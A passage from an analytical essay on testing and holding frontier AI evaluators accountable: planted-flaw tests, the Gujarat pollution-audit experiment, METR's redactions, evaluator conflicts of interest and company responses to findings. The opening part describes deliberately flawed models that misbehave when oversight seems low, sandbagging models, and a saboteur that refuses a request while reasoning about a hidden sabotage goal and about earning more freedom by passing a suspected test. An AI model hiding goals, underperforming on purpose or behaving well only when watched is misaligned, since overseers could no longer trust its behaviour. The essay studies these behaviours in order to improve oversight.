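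There is good reason to include models like Kane's five flawed ones, each of which misbehaved only when its instructions suggested that there was little oversight. An examiner could plant similar flaws, with signs of oversight that range from obvious to subtle, to find out whether an evaluator's tests are realistic enough to bring out the behaviour. But a rule trained into a model is cruder than real suspicion, so success wouldn't prove that the evaluator could catch a model that works out for itself when nobody is watching.

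The results would depend on access as well as skill. In Anthropic's test, an employee in a simulated emergency pressed one of the saboteurs to release a model without permission. The saboteur refused, but its reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and considered that the request might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom later. An evaluator who saw only the refusal would have thought the saboteur was behaving well. If one evaluator can read a model's reasoning and another can't, their scores shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

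### Danger, consent and trust

Building a flawed frontier model on purpose is risky. The July attack on Hugging Face started in a test that OpenAI thought it had isolated. Planted flaws can also spread beyond what the examiner intended. Treutlein's saboteur models were supposed to sabotage only Anthropic's work, but they sometimes sabotaged unrelated coding tasks too.

The examiner can limit the danger by planting behaviours that do little harm, such as sabotaging a dummy project. AuditBench's models and Kane's carry their flaws in small add-ons to an existing model, so removing the add-on restores the original. It would be wrong to give a model a new ability to build weapons just to test an evaluator. For capability tests, the examiner could instead take a harmless ability the model already has and hide it, as in the sandbagging game.

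Making convincing models takes time. Taylor and Bloom found it difficult to plant sandbagging without damaging a model's general ability to use tools, which could give the flaw away. They also built another sandbagger, Willow, that was more likely to understand it was underperforming on purpose, but it wasn't ready in time for the game. An examiner with a small budget should start with log incidents and false claims, and use public models for declared tests.

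Red-team seeding requires the company's consent. Companies have some reason to agree, because a clean report from an evaluator with a good score does more for their reputation. They may still refuse because of the work involved or the risk of a leak. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agrees that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Evaluators with that right could at least tell the public which companies had refused.

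The evaluator also has to consent, which the volunteers who maintain Linux did not do. Even with consent, an evaluator that knows some documents are false may start to distrust everything it reads. It might also waste days on a planted problem, leaving less time for real ones. The examiner should therefore plant few flaws in each assessment and pay for extra time. Staff should never have to lie in conversation, so the few who know about a flaw should stay out of meetings about it.

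Some distrust might help embedded evaluators in particular. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who share an office and go for drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them. Normally, checking a friend's figures against the logs can feel like an accusation, but it's a routine part of the job when everybody knows that an examiner may have altered the figures.

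### What a good score would show

Suppose an evaluator finds 27 of 30 planted log incidents and raises no false alarms in 30 sound sets of logs. The examiner could fairly report that the evaluator finds between about 73% and 98% of incidents of these kinds, and that its false alarm rate is probably below 10%. Both estimates would assume the same access and time as in the test. A government could use the result to choose between evaluators for similar work.

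The score would not cover kinds of flaw that nobody had thought to plant. If these make up a share u of all serious flaws, and the evaluator finds a share d of the familiar kinds, its overall detection rate is somewhere between:

(1 − u) × d and (1 − u) × d + u

If d is 90% and u is 30%, this gives a range of 63% to 93%. Planting more flaws of the familiar kinds would not narrow it, and nobody knows the actual value of u. The examiner can reduce u by adding new kinds of flaw as incidents reveal them. Until July 2026, for example, hardly anyone would have thought to plant hundreds of agents coordinating through a message board.

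A poor score can support a stronger conclusion than a good one. If an evaluator finds only 5 of 20 flaws that other teams found easily with the same access, its detection rate for such flaws is probably below 50%. The evaluator might still be good at finding unfamiliar flaws, but a company or government would need separate evidence of that before relying on its clean reports.

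## Does the evaluator report what it finds, and does the report change anything?

Planted-flaw tests mostly measure whether an evaluator finds a flaw. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality also requires the auditor to report it, and an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has reasons to keep quiet. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

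### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the new system.

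| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year, and 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Repeat measurements | One unannounced round at the end, for research only | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings throughout |

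Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated the measurements, testing for the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.

Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, and 73% of their readings were in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat measurements, 59% of factories were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Auditors were evidently inventing readings that were legal but not implausibly low. Factories could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, far less than it cost to take the samples, so many auditors can't have taken them all. This makes it hard to separate DeAngelo's two factors, because an auditor who has already decided what to report has no reason to take measurements.

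The published figures can be used to estimate what share of violations auditors reported, across all pollutants. We divide the share of readings that auditors reported as over the limit by the share that the repeat measurements put over it:

Ordinary rules: 15.5% ÷ 44.3% ≈ 35%

New rules: 33.1% ÷ 38.5% ≈ 86%

This is rough, since pollution can change between two visits and an auditor may occasionally report a violation that isn't there. Duflo and colleagues' own measure shows an equally large improvement, with auditors under the new rules about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit.

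In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. The effect of the new rules therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors. Similarly, an AI evaluator's record of honest reporting under one contract may be a poor guide to what it would do under another.

We can't tell which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements as a package. We have some evidence on the accuracy bonus, which started a year later. Reported pollution jumped at that point in the factories under the new rules but not in the others. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher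 fees alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have pocketed the money. Repeat measurements alone might not have worked either, because a factory could still have hired the most lenient auditor.

The reports also changed what factories did. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. J-PAL, the research network that the four economists belong to, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the fall came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This fits the idea that honest reports led factories to clean up only where they had reason to fear the regulator's response. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit,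 but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence who audited whom. Frontier AI still mostly works like Gujarat's old system. Companies choose their own evaluators under the White House accord, and GovAI notes that an Illinois measure, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly compliance audit. Random assignment would be harder in AI because Gujarat had dozens of interchangeable audit firms, while AI has a few evaluators with different specialities. A government could still choose at random from those qualified for a given job, once there are enough of them.

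### What METR left out

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is unusual because METR explained how the participating companies could influence it:

- A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
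- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".
- METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies' capabilities or safety.

METR said its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the project and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist.

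METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions and says that none of the redacted information was important to them, except where the report notes otherwise. The companies had no right to approve the final report, though some earlier agreements had given them that right. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response. METR also described the project as a pilot that wasn't designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer disclosure standards in future.

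This is a fairly good defence of the main conclusion, which was uncomfortable for all four companies. Any careful author leaves out weak claims that don't matter much. But METR had an incentive to judge unflattering claims weak or unimportant, and readers can't check those decisions.

Companies' right to withdraw without readers being told is a bigger problem. Suppose six companies join an assessment, and the two with the worst results withdraw. The published report could be accurate about the other four and still make the industry look much safer than it is. There is no evidence that this happened in METR's pilot, but readers would not have known if it had. Avoiding comparisons between companies is also a drawback, because a government may need to know that one company is far more careless than the rest.

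METR does publish harsh verdicts. On 8 May 2026, less than two weeks before the Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no".

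METR released two versions of this review, one of the report as first received and one that allowed for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded, which they can't do with the Frontier Risk Report, but they still can't see all the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public information, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

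### How independent are the evaluators?

In Gujarat, the obvious conflict of interest was money, but AI evaluators also depend on companies for access to their models. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it model access and free tokens. A central fund like Gujarat's would therefore do little to reduce METR's dependence on the companies, because only they can provide that access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that because companies hold the necessary data and models, they largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work and what the public learns.

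Other evaluators do get money from the companies they assess. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards for frontier models. AI companies did 68% of these evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of the organisations that helped to evaluate them. Much of the rest of the money came from a small number of philanthropic and government sources, which creates a different worry. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk.

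Critics therefore suspect that an evaluator that needs access may play problems down, while one whose donors and staff believe AI is very dangerous may play them up. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators are under pressure to produce dramatic results about what new models can do, because these attract media attention. He would prefer evaluators to be ordinary businesses with less of a mission, and to leave campaigning for more evaluation to others. That might reduce exaggeration, but a business that needs repeat customers would have more reason to please the companies it evaluates, as Gujarat's auditors did.

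The most detailed recent criticism is about staff conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor during an evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.

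Bak-Coleman found real cases that the question misses. One member of METR's team for a recent assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and METR could still correctly answer "No". Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Neither case proves that anyone softened a finding, but a reader who relied on the checklist wouldn't have known about either. Bak-Coleman's source for the first case is METR's own disclosures.

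AEF-1 also bars a company from controlling the organisation that evaluates it, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. Disclosure seems sufficient for a small stake but not for a controlling one.

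Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The checklist could include questions about the previous four years and any current job talks, and evaluators could remove anyone in such talks from the team. A long ban on moving between evaluators and companies would have bigger drawbacks, because few people can do this work and many of them learned it at an AI company.

The AI Evaluator Forum proposed stronger terms for embedded evaluators in its open letter of September 2026. The signatories want evaluators to be protected from retaliation, to have full editorial control, and to be able to speak to a company's board without going through its managers. They also want companies to limit non-disclosure agreements and bring in several evaluation organisations that are free to say where they disagree. Companies could redact findings only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual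 property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

These terms would have prevented the broad redactions that METR allowed, though "intellectual property" could still cover a lot at an AI company. They don't mention silent withdrawal. The letter also asks for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but a company could honour every condition and then not invite the evaluator back. Bak-Coleman makes the same objection to AEF-1. The best protection would be a legal right of access. Without one, a multi-year contract would at least prevent a company from ending the work over one unflattering report.

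### Do companies act on what evaluators publish?

An evaluator can publish a finding that changes nothing. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the largest study so far of whether published findings lead to change, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* They collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed them down in stages.

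| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in them | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met the researchers' criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

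A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly said what prompted it. A general promise to take safety seriously would not count.

This strict definition makes sense for measuring what the public can verify, but it can't be used to estimate how often companies fix problems. Companies have good reasons to repair some weaknesses quietly, especially those that an attacker could use. If they had privately fixed half of the 154 findings, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. Assuming the announced fixes were real, the true share could be anywhere from 14%, if there were no private fixes, to 100%.

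The study also can't include findings that evaluators gave to companies and never published. Companies might act on these more readily because they wouldn't be publicly embarrassed, or might ignore them because there is no outside scrutiny. The definition may also exclude some useful responses, such as the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its risk report, which would have corrected an argument rather than a model. If a finding was a false alarm, the company was right to do nothing.

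Casper and colleagues found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They suggest borrowing formal procedures for response and follow-up from industries such as food, drugs and finance.

GovAI proposes a practical version of this for embedded evaluations, in which the company would publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt and how, then report its progress. If the company also had to respond to every serious finding by describing a fix or explaining why it disagreed, researchers could count much more of what they now can't see. For a sensitive fix, the company could let the evaluator test it privately and publish only the result.

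### Is an influential evaluator a good one?

It's tempting to score evaluators by how often companies act on their reports, since preventing harm is the point of the work. But the score would depend heavily on the company:

influence = share of flaws the evaluator finds and reports × share of those that the company fixes

Suppose one evaluator finds and reports 80% of the flaws at a company that fixes a quarter of those reported. Another finds and reports 40% at a company that fixes three quarters. The first evaluator reports twice as large a share of the flaws, but its work leads to fixes for only 20% of all flaws, compared with 30% for the second. Something similar happened in Gujarat. Auditors reported moderate violations more honestly too, but the factories responsible had little to fear from the regulator and did little about them.

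How much a report changes depends partly on the evaluator. Engineers can act more easily on a description of the exact conditions in which a model misbehaved than on a statement of general concern. An evaluator that reports a flaw a month before release will usually achieve more than one that reports it the day after. To measure the evaluator's contribution, researchers could compare how the same company responds to findings of similar severity from different evaluators. Even then, an evaluator could raise its score by reporting only problems that are easy to fix, and the company might respond better to evaluators it likes.

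An evaluator's influence therefore mostly measures the company's willingness to act, and an evaluator that a company ignores may still be excellent. The Belfer Center's 86% should count much more against companies and governments than against evaluators.

### How to measure reporting itself

A more direct way to measure reporting is to compare what an evaluator concluded in private with what it published. Before a company sees a draft, the evaluator could give a third party a list of its serious findings that it can't later change. After publication, a referee would count how many findings the evaluator had published in full, weakened, or left out. The referee could publish these numbers without revealing any secrets. METR's private reports to companies already contain most of the necessary material.

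The two lists can differ for a good reason. If the company points out a real mistake, the evaluator should drop the finding. The referee would need to see the company's comments and decide whether they justified each change.

The evaluator should also log each redaction, including who asked for it, why, whether the evaluator objected, and whether it affected a conclusion. GovAI recommends that evaluators flag redactions that are material to a report's conclusions. Publishing the total number of redactions would help too. If an evaluator flags 2 of 50 as material, readers would then know that it judged the other 48 immaterial, and they might want to check those judgements. The evaluator could also announce the participating companies before the work starts, so that a withdrawal would not go unnoticed.

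An evaluator that knows about these comparisons may avoid writing down an awkward finding. Planted findings address this problem, because the examiner knows what was there to find. The examiner would have to keep the answer key secret until the evaluator had finished responding to the company's comments, which is longer than in an ordinary planted-flaw test, and then remove the planted material before publication. The company staff who comment on the draft shouldn't know about the planting. Because of the delay, the examiner should plant only findings that are embarrassing but couldn't affect a decision to release a model, such as a false claim about how quickly staff review alerts.

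Suppose the examiner plants 20 such findings over several assessments. The evaluator notes 16 of them in its locked list, and 12 survive in the final text:

found: 16 ÷ 20 = 80%

reported, once found: 12 ÷ 16 = 75%

found and reported: 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

The last figure directly measures audit quality, as DeAngelo defines it, for findings of this kind. With only 16 findings to track, the true reporting rate could plausibly be from 48% to 93%, so an examiner would need to combine several years of results.

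The evaluator might also have cut the missing four to save space. The examiner could check this by planting some errors that make the company look worse than it is. For example, a draft risk report might say that monitors cover 80% of the company's AI agents when the logs show 95%. If the evaluator publishes nearly all the corrections that make the company look better but only half of those that make it look worse, lack of space can't be the explanation.
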